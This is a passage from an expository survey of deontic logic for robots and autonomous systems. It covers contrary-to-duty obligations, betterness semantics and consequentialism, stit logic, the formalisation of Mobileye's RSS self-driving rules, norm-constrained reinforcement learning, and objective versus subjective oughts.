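Rules 2 and 3 both concern cottages with fences, but rule 3 is an exception to rule 1, while rule 2 applies after someone has broken rule 1.

| Cottage | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Inland, no fence | complies |
| Inland, white fence | breaks rule 1, obeys rule 2 |
| Inland, green fence | breaks rules 1 and 2 |
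| By the sea, white fence | complies |

The inland owner with a white fence has chosen the best kind of fence but must still pay any fine for having one. Under a logic in which rule 2 overrides rule 1, there would be no fine, and the second and fourth cottages would get the same verdict. A building robot using such a logic could put up a white fence inland and report that it had followed every rule. A hospital robot using it would treat the rule "if you give a patient the wrong drug, call a doctor" as permission to give the wrong drug, as long as it then called one.

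The difference is not clear from the English sentences, so the code's author has to mark it. Rule 2 as written also covers fences by the sea. But if its purpose is to limit the harm of a forbidden fence, it has no purpose there, and a green fence by the sea may be acceptable.

Some defeasible logics cancel the original duty, but Daniel Bonevac's, from 1998, does not. It gives factual detachment precedence over deontic detachment, so someone who breaks a promise still has a duty to keep it, and also has a duty to apologise. Only the derived duty *not* to apologise disappears. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this a possible fault, since the apology seems to violate the derived duty. Prakken and Sergot take the opposite view in the dog example, where they say the owner owes a fine for the dog but not for the sign. Their view is more convincing, because few people would count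 an apology as a second offence. Defeasible rules may therefore be a good way to handle derived duties, as long as they leave the original ones in force.

### Recording the violation

Meyer and colleagues keep the original duty by giving each violation its own symbol. If a borrower p fails to return a book b on time, the formula V_return(p, b) becomes true, and a second rule then requires p to pay the fine. The software can then report the violation and the remedy separately. A related approach, common in logic programs, encodes obligations as constraints. In *Towards a Temporal Account of Contrary-to-Duty Constraints over Complex Actions*, Claßen and Delgrande develop this approach for the situation calculus, a standard formalism for reasoning about action and change.

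A logic with a symbol for violations can still give unacceptable results after the first violation. In a system that Meyer published in 1988, an act is forbidden if it leads to a state of violation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents an argument by Albert Anglberger that starts from a theorem of this system, which says that if an act is forbidden, so is that act followed by any other. Together with the system's definitions, this theorem implies that once someone has done something forbidden, every further act is forbidden, and so is every omission. For example, a robot that gave a patient the wrong drug would be forbidden to call a doctor and forbidden not to. Adding a ban on conflicting duties, the counterpart of axiom D, makes the problem worse, because it then follows that no act that anyone can perform is forbidden.

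## Ranking possible worlds, and whether this builds in consequentialism

Standard deontic logic (SDL) divides worlds into ideal and non-ideal ones. This gives no guidance to a robot that has already given a patient the wrong drug, because every world it can still reach is non-ideal, whether or not it calls a doctor. A betterness ordering ranks worlds from better to worse, so the robot can look for the best world it can still reach.

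Sven Danielsson and Bengt Hansson proposed this semantics for conditional obligation in 1968 and 1969, and Bas van Fraassen, David Lewis and Lennart Åqvist developed it. *Preference Semantics for Hansson-type Dyadic Deontic Logic* (Parent 2021) surveys the resulting systems. These systems handle broken duties well, but they define what people ought to do in terms of what is best. This looks like consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best outcome.

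### Chisholm's case with four worlds

A model has the same parts as in SDL, except that its relation is ≥, where a ≥ b means "a is at least as good as b". World a is strictly better than b if a ≥ b holds and b ≥ a does not. The central definition is:

O(q|p) is true when q holds in all the best worlds where p holds.

P(q|p) is true when q holds in at least one of the best worlds where p holds. An unconditional duty O(q) depends on the best worlds overall, which correspond to SDL's ideal worlds.

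Chisholm's story about Jones and his neighbours needs four worlds:

| World | Jones goes (g) | Jones tells them (t) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | yes | yes | best |
| w2 | yes | no | middle |
| w3 | no | no | middle |
| w4 | no | yes | worst |

Suppose that w3 is the actual world. All four sentences are true there:

1. O(g) is true because Jones goes in w1, the best world overall.
2. O(t|g) is true because w1 is better than w2, the other world where he goes.
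3. O(¬t|¬g) is true because w3 is better than w4, the other world where he stays at home.
4. ¬g is true because Jones does not go in w3.

The sentences are therefore consistent, and they are also independent. For example, swapping the ranks of w3 and w4 makes the third sentence false and leaves the others true.

The solution works only because the semantics blocks both factual detachment and the inference from a duty to the same duty under an added condition. O(t) is true at w3 but O(t|¬g) is false, so a general duty need not hold in a special case. A robot therefore cannot simply apply a general rule to its particular situation, and how far it can do so depends on the ranking.

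### What the ranking must be like

Åqvist's system E, which *Dyadic obligations* (2024) describes as the weakest known logic of this family, makes no assumptions about the ranking. At the other extreme is Åqvist's system G. As *A Note on Nesting in Dyadic Deontic Logic* (2017) sets it out, G requires every world to be at least as good as itself and also makes three more substantial assumptions:

- Transitivity: if a ≥ b and b ≥ c, then a ≥ c.
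- Completeness: for any two worlds, at least one is at least as good as the other.
- The limit assumption: if p is possible, some p-worlds are best.

"Best" can mean two things here. A world is *optimal* if it is at least as good as every alternative, and *maximal* if no alternative is strictly better. The two coincide when every pair of worlds can be ranked, but can differ otherwise. Suppose a robot can save either of two patients but not both, and neither outcome is at least as good as the other. Both outcomes are maximal, so the robot may save either patient. But neither is optimal, so if "best" means optimal, there are no best worlds, and every sentence is vacuously true in all of them. Everything is then obligatory, including both saving the first patient and not saving the first patient. This is a crude model of a moral dilemma, because it also makes unrelated acts obligatory, such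 as burning the hospital down.

Parent's survey shows which principles each assumption adds. With "best" read as "maximal", the main results are:

| Assumption | Principle it adds | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Some p-worlds are best whenever p is possible | O(q\|p) → ¬O(¬q\|p), for possible p | Duties never conflict |
| Every p-world is best or worse than a best one | O(q\|p) ∧ O(r\|p) → O(r\|p ∧ q) | Doing one duty does not cancel another |
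| The previous assumption, plus transitivity and completeness | P(q\|p) ∧ O(r\|p) → O(r\|p ∧ q) | Doing something permitted does not cancel a duty |

The first row is the conditional version of axiom D. It replaces the claim that duties never conflict with the claim that every possible situation has a best outcome, which can fail even when the ranking is complete. For example, if a robot can always make a patient slightly more comfortable, there is no best world. Lewis, among others, rejected the limit assumption. His definition avoids it by requiring only that some world with p and q be better than every world with p and without q.

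Cycles in the ranking are another problem. If a hospital committee ranks outcomes by voting on pairs, majorities can prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, so that none is best. According to Parent, Sven Ove Hansson suggested in 2009 that one world should count as at least as good as another if a chain of such comparisons connects them. All three outcomes are then equally good, and the committee may choose any of them.

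Completeness alone adds no theorems. Nor does transitivity alone, as long as "best" means "maximal". Together, they can matter. Suppose a robot has a free hour and three options:

- a: sit with a patient in the west wing and tell the nurse
- b: sit with a patient in the east wing and not tell the nurse
- c: sort laboratory samples in the east wing and tell the nurse

Option a is better than b, but nobody can compare sorting samples with keeping patients company, so c is neither better nor worse than the others. The best options are a and c, since nothing is better than either, so the robot ought to tell the nurse and may work in the east wing. But given that it works in the east wing, a is excluded, nothing left is better than b or c, and the duty to tell the nurse disappears. A complete and transitive ranking rules this out, which is an advantage for anyone who wants predictable robots,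 but it requires deciding how sorting samples compares with keeping patients company.

### The case for calling it consequentialism

*Deontology Is Compatible with Act-Consequentialism*, a guest post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, describes act-consequentialism as telling agents how to rank the worlds they could bring about and then directing them to bring about the highest-ranked one. Hansson's definition has the same form if p describes the options open to an agent, since it defines what is right by what is better. Åqvist's models also apply a single ranking to everyone and count only the best as fulfilling a duty. Non-consequentialists reject all of these assumptions.

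Constraints are hard to represent with a single ranking of worlds. Suppose Ann can stop Ben from killing five people only by killing one person herself. Many moral philosophers think she must not do it. Let A be the world where Ann kills one person and Ben kills nobody, and B the world where Ben kills five and Ann kills nobody. If worlds with fewer killings rank higher, A is better and Ann ought to kill. A designer can rank B above A instead, so that Ann ought not to kill. But if Ben faces a choice between the same two worlds, the constraint requires him to choose A, while the new ranking obliges him to kill five people. Ann's duty requires B to rank above A and Ben's requires the reverse, so no single ranking can give both.

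*Consequentialize This* (Brown 2011) uses a similar pair of worlds to show that consequentialism cannot accommodate such constraints. Brown admits that two people may never choose between the same worlds, in which case the argument would fail. That doubt matters less for robots and for formal models, which often have only a few worlds, each described by a few sentences. A maker could rank killings by the first robot below everything else, but copying that ranking into a second robot would give the second a duty to kill in order to stop the first from killing.

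Acts beyond duty test the assumption that only the best available world is permissible. At the end of a shift, a nurse may go home, though it would be better to spend the night with a frightened patient. If the world where the nurse stays is ranked strictly higher, going home is forbidden. If the two worlds are ranked equally, the nurse may go home, but the ranking no longer shows that staying would have been better.

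One response is to distinguish "ought" from "must". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, "Although you can skip the meeting, you ought to attend", makes sense only if "ought" is weaker than "must". The best worlds may then determine what the nurse ought to do, while a lower standard determines what the nurse must do. This is plausible as an account of English, but a robot that may perform only permissible acts needs the lower standard, which the ranking alone does not supply. In *Semantics for more plausible deontic logics*, Sven Ove Hansson (2002) instead links permission to the ranking by proposing that whatever is better than something permitted is itself permitted. If going home is permitted and staying is better, then staying is also permitted, and neither has to be the best option.

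### Rankings without goodness

Benzmüller and colleagues point out that "betterness" is only deontic logicians' name for a relation that other fields call preference. The relation could rank worlds by how well people comply with norms, since the mathematics does not require it to measure how good a world is.

The linguist Angelika Kratzer's theory of words such as "must" shows how this could work. It begins with a set of sentences, the *ordering source*, which might list what a law or a hospital's rulebook requires. One world ranks at least as high as another if it makes true every sentence on the list that the other makes true. For Chisholm's case, the list could contain three norms:

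| World | Go | If you go, tell | If you don't go, don't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | kept | kept | kept |
| w2 | kept | broken | kept |
| w3 | broken | kept | kept |
| w4 | broken | kept | broken |

World w1 satisfies every norm, so it ranks first. World w3 satisfies all the norms that w4 does and more, so it ranks above w4. World w2 is not comparable with w3 or w4, but none of Chisholm's sentences depends on that. The list therefore gives the same four verdicts as before, without any judgement about whether the neighbours are better off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* calls models of this general kind "two-layer structures" because they contain both a ranking and the reasons for it.

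This is a good answer to the claim that a ranking must measure value, but it does not produce the constraint on killing. If the shared list has one norm against Ann killing and another against Ben killing, Ann breaks the first in world A and Ben breaks the second in world B. Neither world ranks above the other, so Ann may kill. The ranking gives her the right duty only if it uses a list of her own, which requires her not to kill and leaves out Ben's duties.

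The ranking therefore has to depend on the agent, and sometimes on the time. If someone must not kill one person today, even to avoid killing five tomorrow, her ranking today has to give special importance to today's killings. Philosophers who restate other theories in consequentialist terms often allow such rankings. In an example from *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, an absolute ban on lying becomes an instruction that each agent assign infinite disvalue to her own lies.

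Brown asks whether such a theory is still consequentialist and considers a comparison with a race. Each runner wants to win, so in one sense they share a goal, although only one of them can achieve it. To represent a shared goal of this kind, he ranks pairs of a world and a person instead of worlds. But no choice depends on how a pair containing Ann compares with one containing Ben, so many different rankings give the same verdicts, and nothing singles out one of them as *the* good that everyone ought to maximise. Brown concludes that such a theory gives each person something different to maximise.

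For someone building a system, whether the logic is called consequentialist matters less than how its rankings are structured. A system for several agents needs several rankings if its moral code contains constraints. Logics with more than one ranking already exist. *Preference Semantics for Deontic Logic Part II* (Goble 2004) uses multiple rankings to represent different normative standards, such as law and morality, and distinguishes two general senses of "ought" on this basis.

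### Can every theory be turned into a ranking?

A bolder defence of betterness semantics is that a ranking can reproduce the verdicts of any moral theory and so commits its users to none. Brown quotes James Dreier's method, which is to build into the consequences whatever features of an act are relevant according to the theory. If promises must not be broken, a broken promise becomes a bad consequence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, part of the attraction is keeping the appealing idea behind act-consequentialism without utilitarianism's counterintuitive implications. Claims about the method's scope are somewhat guarded. As quoted in *Going Algorithmic*, Dreier applies it to each "plausible" moral view and Douglas Portmore to any "remotely plausible" one.

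Brown argues that some familiar theories resist the recipe. He makes things easy for his opponents by letting "the good" mean whatever people ought to maximise, so they can choose any theory of value they like. A theory is then consequentialist if, for exactly one complete and transitive ranking of worlds, the right options in every choice are the top-ranked ones. He proves that this is equivalent to three conditions:

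- Agent neutrality: the same options are right for anyone who faces the same choice.
- No moral dilemmas: every choice has at least one right option.
- Dominance: if x is right and y is wrong in one choice, y is never right in any choice that includes x.

The constraint on killing violates agent neutrality. A theory with absolute prohibitions that can conflict violates the ban on dilemmas. Brown invents a "satisficing" utilitarianism that violates dominance, on which an option is right if it produces at least 80% as much well-being as every alternative.

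| Well-being of the options | Least that is acceptable | Right options |
|---|---|---|
| 120, 100, 80 | 96 | 120, 100 |
| 100, 80, 60 | 80 | 100, 80 |

In the first choice, 100 is right and 80 is wrong. In the second, both are right, so dominance fails and no complete, transitive ranking is consistent with these verdicts.

Hansson's definition does not require transitivity. Let x ≥ y mean that x contains at least 80% as much well-being as y. The optimal worlds are then exactly those that satisficing utilitarianism permits. This relation is complete but not transitive, since 80 ≥ 100 and 100 ≥ 120, but not 80 ≥ 120. It has only a weaker property that *Normative Conditional Reasoning as a Fragment of HOL* (2023) calls quasi-transitivity, which means that "strictly better" is transitive. The demand for the very best comes from transitivity, which a designer can leave out, so System E can represent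 a theory that is not consequentialist in Brown's sense.

The case of the robot with a free hour also violates dominance. With all three options open, c is right and b is wrong, but if a is unavailable, both are right. Brown notes that dominance can fail in this way if the ranking has gaps and "best" means "maximal". He thinks consequentialists should read "best" this way. If someone promises to show a visitor one of the most impressive sights in Britain, Salisbury Cathedral keeps the promise as long as no sight is more impressive, even if nobody can compare it with Stonehenge. Reading "best" as "maximal" also excludes dilemmas whenever the number of options is finite. *Consequentializing moral dilemmas* argues, against Brown, that there are at least five ways to construct versions of consequentialism that match theories with dilemmas.

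Even E requires that an option among the best in a large set also be among the best in any smaller set that contains it. A polite guest who never takes the largest slice of cake may take the medium slice when there is a larger one, but not when the only alternative is a small one. No ranking of the slices gives both verdicts. A designer can keep a ranking by following Dreier's recipe and treating "taking the largest slice on offer" as a feature of the outcome. Used without limit, the recipe can fit any set of verdicts, but a ranking of such finely described outcomes cannot be used to predict verdicts on choices that nobody has judged yet.

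Betterness semantics thus formally assumes that some relation between worlds generates the right duties. This assumption is weak in E and becomes stronger with each condition in G. The claim that the relation measures value is a further, substantive one that the logic does not require. Even Brown's definition concerns only *which* acts are right and leaves open whether they are right *because* their outcomes are best.

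The difference matters when a designer has to rank a situation nobody foresaw. A designer who thinks the ranking measures value will ask which outcome is better for the people affected, while one who thinks it records compliance will ask what the code requires and may find that no requirement applies.

### From ranks to numbers

A ranking cannot guide a robot that does not know which world it is in. The standard example is the Miners' Puzzle. Ten miners are trapped together in shaft A or shaft B, and nobody knows which. Floodwater is coming, and there are only enough sandbags to block one shaft. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten miners, blocking the wrong one saves none, and blocking neither saves nine. Most people think the rescuers ought to block neither. Hansson's definition implies that they ought to block one, because all ten miners survive in the best worlds, and in each of those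 worlds the rescuers block a shaft.

*From Actions to Obligations* (Cignarale 2026) solves the puzzle by giving each world a numerical desirability, here the number of miners saved. Its Deontic Action Model Logic, which builds on work by the linguist Daniel Lassiter, averages these numbers over the worlds that the agent considers possible after each action, treating those worlds as equally likely. An agent ought to perform an action with the highest average.

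| Action | Miners in A | Miners in B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The solution depends on how many miners each outcome saves, as well as on how the outcomes rank. If blocking neither shaft saved only four miners, the ranking would be the same, but blocking either shaft would save more miners on average.

The logic can also derive duties to share information. In one example, Alice must choose between two drugs for a patient. The first almost always works, but not for people with a certain allergy, and the second works 40% of the time for everyone. Bethany knows that the patient has the allergy, but Alice does not. Given what Alice knows, the first drug scores 50 and the second 40, so she ought to give the first. If Bethany tells her about the allergy, the first drug's score falls to zero and Alice ought to give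 the second. Bethany therefore ought to tell her, even though the model contains no rule about sharing information.

Some features of the logic need more work. When two actions tie for the highest average, the agent ought to do each of them, even if doing both is impossible. If the rescuers' only options were to block A or to block B, they would have a duty to block A and a duty to block B, but most people would say they may choose either. The conditional duties also differ from Hansson's. "The agent ought to do α given φ" is true only if φ holds after α, so we cannot use the formula to say in advance what Jones should do if he stays at home.

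One of the printed axioms is also incorrect. Under this axiom, an agent ought to do α given ¬φ exactly when the agent can do α and it is false that the agent ought to do α given φ. This fails for any available action that is not the best. In the miners' case, the semantics makes "the rescuers ought to block A given φ" false for every φ, while the axiom makes it true for either φ or ¬φ. Adding the condition that α has the highest average fixes the axiom. Without that condition, a theorem prover could derive a duty to block A.

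The charge of consequentialism is much stronger against this logic than against system E. All agents share the same desirabilities, only the highest average is acceptable, and a large enough gain can outweigh any loss. Cignarale plans to explore values that differ between agents and alternatives to averaging. A designer could also enter numbers that represent compliance with norms, but an absolute ban on killing would still be difficult to express, because desirabilities are natural numbers and so cannot represent infinite disvalue. The designer could give killing a large finite penalty instead, but would have to decide how large before knowing what else might be at stake.

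## Agents and their choices: stit logic

In SDL, O(m) does not specify whether the robot, a nurse or a porter ought to bring the medicine. A ranking of worlds does not specify this either, because it compares whole outcomes, which one robot rarely controls. An engineer needs to know what a particular robot ought to do, given its options and what other agents may do at the same time.

The logic must represent what the robot can do, as well as adding the robot's name to the operator. In *Algorithmic Ethics*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021) distinguish four claims about a self-driving car: that it will change lanes, that it can, that it sees to it that it does, and that it ought to. A car that skids into the next lane changes lanes without seeing to it that it does. Stit logic, short for "sees to it that", can express all four claims. It grew out of work by the philosopher Nuel Belnap and others.

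### Moments, histories and actions

Stit logic uses the same tree of histories as the temporal solutions to Chisholm's puzzle, and its branching points are called moments. Each action available to an agent at a moment is the set of histories that remain possible once the agent has taken it. Every history through the moment belongs to exactly one of these actions. Choosing an action narrows the future without fixing it, because the outcome also depends on chance and other agents.

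Does(R, p) means "R sees to it that p", and it is true when p holds in every history consistent with R's action. Suppose a robot R can carry medicine up the stairs, which always works, or put it in a lift that sometimes breaks down. Let m be "the medicine arrives". If R takes the stairs, Does(R, m) is true. If R uses the lift, Does(R, m) is false even when the medicine arrives, because the lift could have broken down.

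On this definition the robot also sees to whatever is inevitable, such as the sunrise. A stricter, "deliberative" version therefore adds that p must fail in at least one history through the moment. Stit logic also assumes that an agent cannot choose now between histories that only separate later, and that no agent's choice can remove an option that another agent has at the same moment.

### I ought to gamble

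In *Agency and Deontic Logic* (2001), John Horty, whose logic the hospital example borrowed, gives each history h a value V(h). Let K and K′ be two of an agent's actions, and let S be any combination of choices by the other agents. Then K′ is at least as good as K if

V(h) ≤ V(h′) for every S, every h in K ∩ S and every h′ in K′ ∩ S.

An action K′ dominates an action K if K′ is at least as good as K but K is not at least as good as K′. The formula O(R, p), read as "R ought to see to it that p", is true when every undominated action guarantees p.

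Horty's gambling example shows how this differs from an ought about outcomes. I have five dollars, which I can keep or bet.

| Action | Result | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble | I win | 10 |
| Gamble | I lose | 0 |
| Keep the money | Nothing changes | 5 |

Ruhr University Bochum's *Session 10* adapts SDL to branching time by replacing ideal worlds with ideal histories. If the ideal histories are the most valuable ones, the two oughts come apart:

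1. The best history is the one where I win, and I gamble in it. So it ought to be that I gamble.
2. Gambling is something I do in that history, so it also ought to be that I see to it that I gamble.
3. Gambling does not dominate keeping the money, because I might lose. Keeping does not dominate gambling, because I might win.
4. Both actions are therefore undominated, and keeping the money does not guarantee that I gamble. So it is false that I ought to gamble.

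For the same reason, it is false that I ought to keep the money. The example shows that "R ought to see to it that p" cannot be defined as "it ought to be that R sees to it that p". The ideal history is the one where I win, but I can only choose a set of histories that also includes the one where I lose. A robot that aimed at the ideal history would bet the hospital's money whenever winning would be better than not betting, however likely it was to lose.

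### Intel's rules for self-driving cars

Mobileye, Intel's driving division, proposed six rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), that would supposedly prevent all accidents if every car followed them. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas translated four of them into Horty's logic, known as dominance act utilitarianism, combined with a standard logic of time. They found the other two, about limited visibility and avoidable accidents, too vague to formalise.

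| Rule | Translation |
|---|---|
| Do not hit someone from behind | The car ought to see to it that it does not hit the car ahead |
| Do not cut in recklessly | The car ought to see to it that it never cuts in recklessly |
| Right of way is given, not taken | Each car ought to see to it that it never proceeds without the right of way, and the cars as a group ought to see to it that one of them has it |
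| Nobody has to wait forever for a perfect gap | A car that wants to change lanes may refrain from waiting until another car gives way |

The second half of the third translation is an addition. Without it, traffic could obey the rule by standing still.

An alternative translation of the first rule is O(car, ¬Does(car, collision)), with the deliberative reading of Does. Few actions can guarantee that no collision will happen over a long stretch of road, and this version requires only that the car not choose an action that guarantees one. This requirement is very weak. A car that pulls out with a 99% chance of a crash satisfies it, because the other driver brakes in time in some of the histories that the car's choice leaves open.

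Shea-Blymyer and Abbas first wrote the third rule as saying that a car ought either not to proceed or to have every other car give way. They then proved that if an agent ought to see to "A or B" and A has become impossible, it ought to see to B. A car that slides into a junction on a wet road can no longer avoid proceeding, so it would have a duty to make every other car give way. They replaced the rule with "if the car does not have the right of way, it does not proceed". But this is equivalent to "the car has the right of way or does not proceed", so the same theorem applies, and the sliding car ought to see to it that it has the right of way.

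In *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020) read the last rule as "you should not wait forever" and formalized it as an obligation. A year later they read it as "you do not have to wait forever" and formalized it as only a weak permission, so an overly cautious car that keeps waiting breaks no rule.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas object mainly to how RSS treats accidents between other cars. Under RSS, a car is responsible only for collisions that involve itself. Yet a driver who keeps braking for no reason can cause the two cars behind to collide. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas formalise Intel's position as a permission to refrain from refraining from bringing about such an accident. In stit logic, refraining from refraining is the same as doing. An agent refrains from bringing about a result when it takes an action that does not guarantee the result, although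 another available action would. While refraining is possible, the only way not to refrain is to take an action that does guarantee the result. RSS would then permit cars to bring about accidents between others.

RSS does have a gap, but the proof covers less than the example suggests. Braking for no reason makes an accident behind the car more likely but doesn't guarantee it, so the driver does not see to the accident in the technical sense. A rule against "seeing to" other people's accidents would therefore not prohibit most of this behaviour.

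### Duties from values, and how to check them

The 2020 paper also shows how Horty's logic generates duties that nobody wrote down. In its example, a car is behind a slower one and can stay in its lane or overtake on the wrong side of the road. Every history where it stays is more valuable than those where it overtakes, so it ought to stay. If it overtakes anyway, the most valuable remaining histories are those where it returns to its lane quickly, so the same values now give it a contrary-to-duty obligation to return within two time steps.

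The method also produces duties with no obvious point. If the motor happens to use little energy in every history where the car stays in its lane, the car ought to see to it that the motor uses little energy. The inheritance rule also holds, so Ross's paradox arises here too. Shea-Blymyer (2021), in *Deontic Logic for Normative Autonomous Systems*, reports an argument by Yuko Murakami that the logic without its operators for time and conditions is essentially SDL.

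Engineers usually model a controller as an automaton, with states and transitions between them, rather than as a tree. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas attach a weight to each transition and a rule for combining weights into the value of a history. The value might be the shortest time to collision at any point along it, for example. Their program then checks whether the car has a duty to see to p:

1. For each action available in the current state, it builds a copy of the automaton that starts with that action.
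2. It finds the highest and lowest values among the histories of each copy.
3. It discards an action if its highest value is below another action's lowest.
4. It uses an ordinary model checker to test whether every history of every remaining action satisfies p.

They tried this on a published controller for joining and leaving a highway. In every state where a collision was possible, the car had no duty to avoid one, even at the next step, because another driver could always hit it. They then changed the model so that a collision could happen only if the car refused to yield and the other driver was aggressive. With a high weight on yielding, a car that is already on the highway and passing an entrance ought to see to it that there is no collision at the next step. With different weights, refusing to yield becomes undominated, so the car loses that duty and is permitted to drive aggressively.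 This kind of check shows which duties follow from the designer's weights, but not whether the weights are right or whether the car will do its duty.

Even in the changed model, the car at the start has no duty to avoid collisions *forever*. An action guarantees p only if p holds whatever happens later, including whatever the car itself does. Since the car could still refuse to yield later, nothing it does at the start guarantees a collision-free trip.

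The third step is also cruder than Horty's definition when the outcome depends on other drivers. Suppose braking has a value of 4 if the other driver is aggressive and 9 if not, while driving on has values of 2 and 8. Braking is better in both cases, so under Horty's definition the car ought to brake if the other driver is modelled as an agent. The program compares only the ranges, 4–9 for braking and 2–8 for driving on, and keeps both actions because the ranges overlap.

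### Training a robot under a constraint

A reinforcement learner is a program that learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) separates the learner's mission from its norms. The reward represents the mission, such as finishing a care patient's morning routine quickly, while the norm is written as a formula, such as "with probability at least 0.85, reach the goal without entering a hazard first".

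The logic of expected act utilitarianism differs from Horty's in two ways. It compares actions by the average value of their histories, weighted by probability. It also evaluates whole strategies, which deals with the problem of the car's own later choices because a strategy settles them in advance.

A policy assigns an action to every state. The learner starts with a policy that satisfies the formula and goes through the states one by one. In each state, it considers only the actions that leave a high enough probability of satisfying the formula, and it switches to the one with the highest expected reward. It stops when no single switch improves the policy. The result is a local optimum, so changing several actions at once might still be better. To escape local optima, the learner can sometimes pick a permitted action at random.

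Makarova and Abbas tested this on two very small environments, and found the best possible policies by checking all of them.

| Environment | Norm | Result without random choices |
|---|---|---|
| 4 states | Reach the target with probability at least 0.4 | Best policy |
| 4 states | Reach the target before another state with probability at least 0.56 | Best policy |
| 6 states | Reach the target with probability at least 0.3 | Local optimum only |
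| 6 states | Reach the goal before any hazard with probability at least 0.85 | Local optimum only |

On the last task, the most successful setting had the agent choose at random 40% of the time, and the agent found the best policy in 42 of 100 runs.

Makarova and Abbas also offer a proof that every new policy continues to satisfy the norm, but the printed algorithm does not ensure this, because it evaluates a new action using the *old* policy's probabilities. For example, suppose a robot in a corridor must reach a ward. It can go there directly or visit a charging room, which has a high reward and a door back to the corridor. Under the old policy, the robot goes from the corridor to the ward, so it would also reach the ward from the charging room, and the charging room passes the test. Once the robot switches, it moves between the corridor and the charging room forever. Makarova and Abbas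 report no such failure, and recomputing the probabilities before accepting a switch would prevent it.

The work also discusses a more philosophical difficulty. In stit logics of this family, duties are supposed to come from values, but here the designer writes the duty down and no function assigns moral values to histories. If simple rewards cannot capture a norm, someone would have to consult the norm itself to decide which histories deserve high values, so the values would not explain the norm. In practice the formula works like a rule in a hospital's code, and the proof about the algorithm does not use stit logic.

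### What the agent knows

Horty's ought depends on the facts, whether or not the agent knows them. He later devised three puzzles to show why this is a problem, and *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2019) uses them to separate two kinds of duty. In these puzzles, somebody has placed a coin on a table and hidden it, and the agent can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet.

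| Puzzle | Right bet | Wrong bet | No bet | Objective ought | Subjective ought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €10 | €0 | €5 | To bet | Neither to bet nor to refrain |
| 2 | €10 | €0 | €10 | Neither to bet nor to refrain | Not to bet |
| 3 | €10 | €0 | €0 | To win | To bet, but not to win |

In the first puzzle, the best action is to bet on heads if the coin shows heads and on tails if it shows tails. Either way the agent ought to bet, and it can work this out without seeing the coin. But an agent that acts on this conclusion may end up with nothing. The earlier gamble did not have this result because its outcome was still open at the time of the choice.

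The subjective ought compares actions across all the situations that the agent cannot tell apart. In the first puzzle, a bet on heads brings 10 in one situation and 0 in the other, while not betting brings 5 in both, so no action dominates and the agent no longer has a duty to bet. In the second, not betting is never worse and sometimes better than either bet, so the agent subjectively ought not to bet. In the third, Ramírez Abarca and Broersen list all three actions as undominated. By their own definition, however, either bet dominates not betting, since it costs nothing and may win. The agent therefore subjectively ought to bet, which is the sensible answer. Their conclusion that it has no subjective duty to win still holds.

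The objective and subjective oughts do not imply each other. A robot can be guided only by the subjective ought, but an investigator who asks afterwards what would have been right may want the objective one. In the subjective logic, an agent always knows its subjective duties.

Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026), in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, draw the same distinction without stit logic. ("Doxastic" means "concerning belief".) They give each norm a weight, and an agent chooses the decision that breaks norms with the lowest total weight. In their example, a car ought to move right when an emergency vehicle approaches (weight 1) and ought not to move right if a cyclist is there (weight 2). An emergency vehicle is approaching, and the car does not know whether a cyclist is there.

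| Decision | Cost with a cyclist | Cost without | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move right | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Stay | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Objectively, the car should move right if there is no cyclist, but subjectively it should stay, because the logic compares the worst case of each option. This rule is more decisive than dominance, which would leave both options open here. It also implies that the agent in the first coin puzzle should not bet.

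The two perspectives always agree if the norms depend only on the agent's own beliefs and those beliefs are accurate. A designer can rewrite the second norm as "do not move right if you cannot rule out a cyclist", and apply the first only when the car can rule one out. Finding the best decision then becomes a standard optimisation problem for which good solvers exist, although Engesser and Ciabattoni have not yet implemented this step.

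The drawback of the rewritten rules is that they let the car block an ambulance when there is no cyclist but the car is unsure. Staying put then breaks the original rule about emergency vehicles but neither of the new ones. A car whose faulty sensor could never rule out a cyclist would never break the new rules by staying put, so a designer who uses such norms also needs one about keeping the sensors working.

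### Values, dominance and the menu

Horty's ought requires a value for every history, but dominance uses only the order of the values, so the verdict in the gambling example would be the same if the win were worth a million dollars. The assumption that a history has the same value for everybody is more controversial. The 2020 paper on RSS calls this a simplification and justifies it on the grounds that all the cars share the goal of avoiding collisions. The assumption rules out the agent-relative rankings that a constraint on killing needs.

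Giving each agent separate values creates a different problem. Shea-Blymyer describes a game in which one player has two left shoes and the other has two right shoes. Each decides how many to give away, and a matching pair is worth more than two unmatched shoes. Each player scores more by keeping both shoes, whatever the other does, so each ought to keep them. Both then score 2, but they would have scored 3 if each had broken this duty and given one shoe away.

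Comparing actions by dominance tends to impose few duties. Suppose a robot can call a doctor for a patient. Such patients nearly always recover with a doctor and nearly always die without one, but there are occasional exceptions both ways. If the robot is the only agent in the model, neither calling nor not calling dominates, so the robot has no duty to call. Comparing expected values gives the right answer here, but it requires probabilities.

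Finally, duties depend on the list of actions in the model. If I can only keep my five dollars or burn them, keeping dominates burning and I ought to keep them. If I can also gamble them, I no longer have that duty, although I still ought not to burn them. Similarly, if the model of a car passing a highway entrance contains only "yield" and "do not yield", the car can never have a duty to sound its horn.

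## Ought implies can as an axiom

In stit logic, an agent has a duty only if one of the agent's choices would fulfil it. This is one version of the principle that ought implies can, which philosophers often credit to Kant. Other versions are weaker or stronger, and a logic can contain some of them without the rest.

### Three principles, then ten

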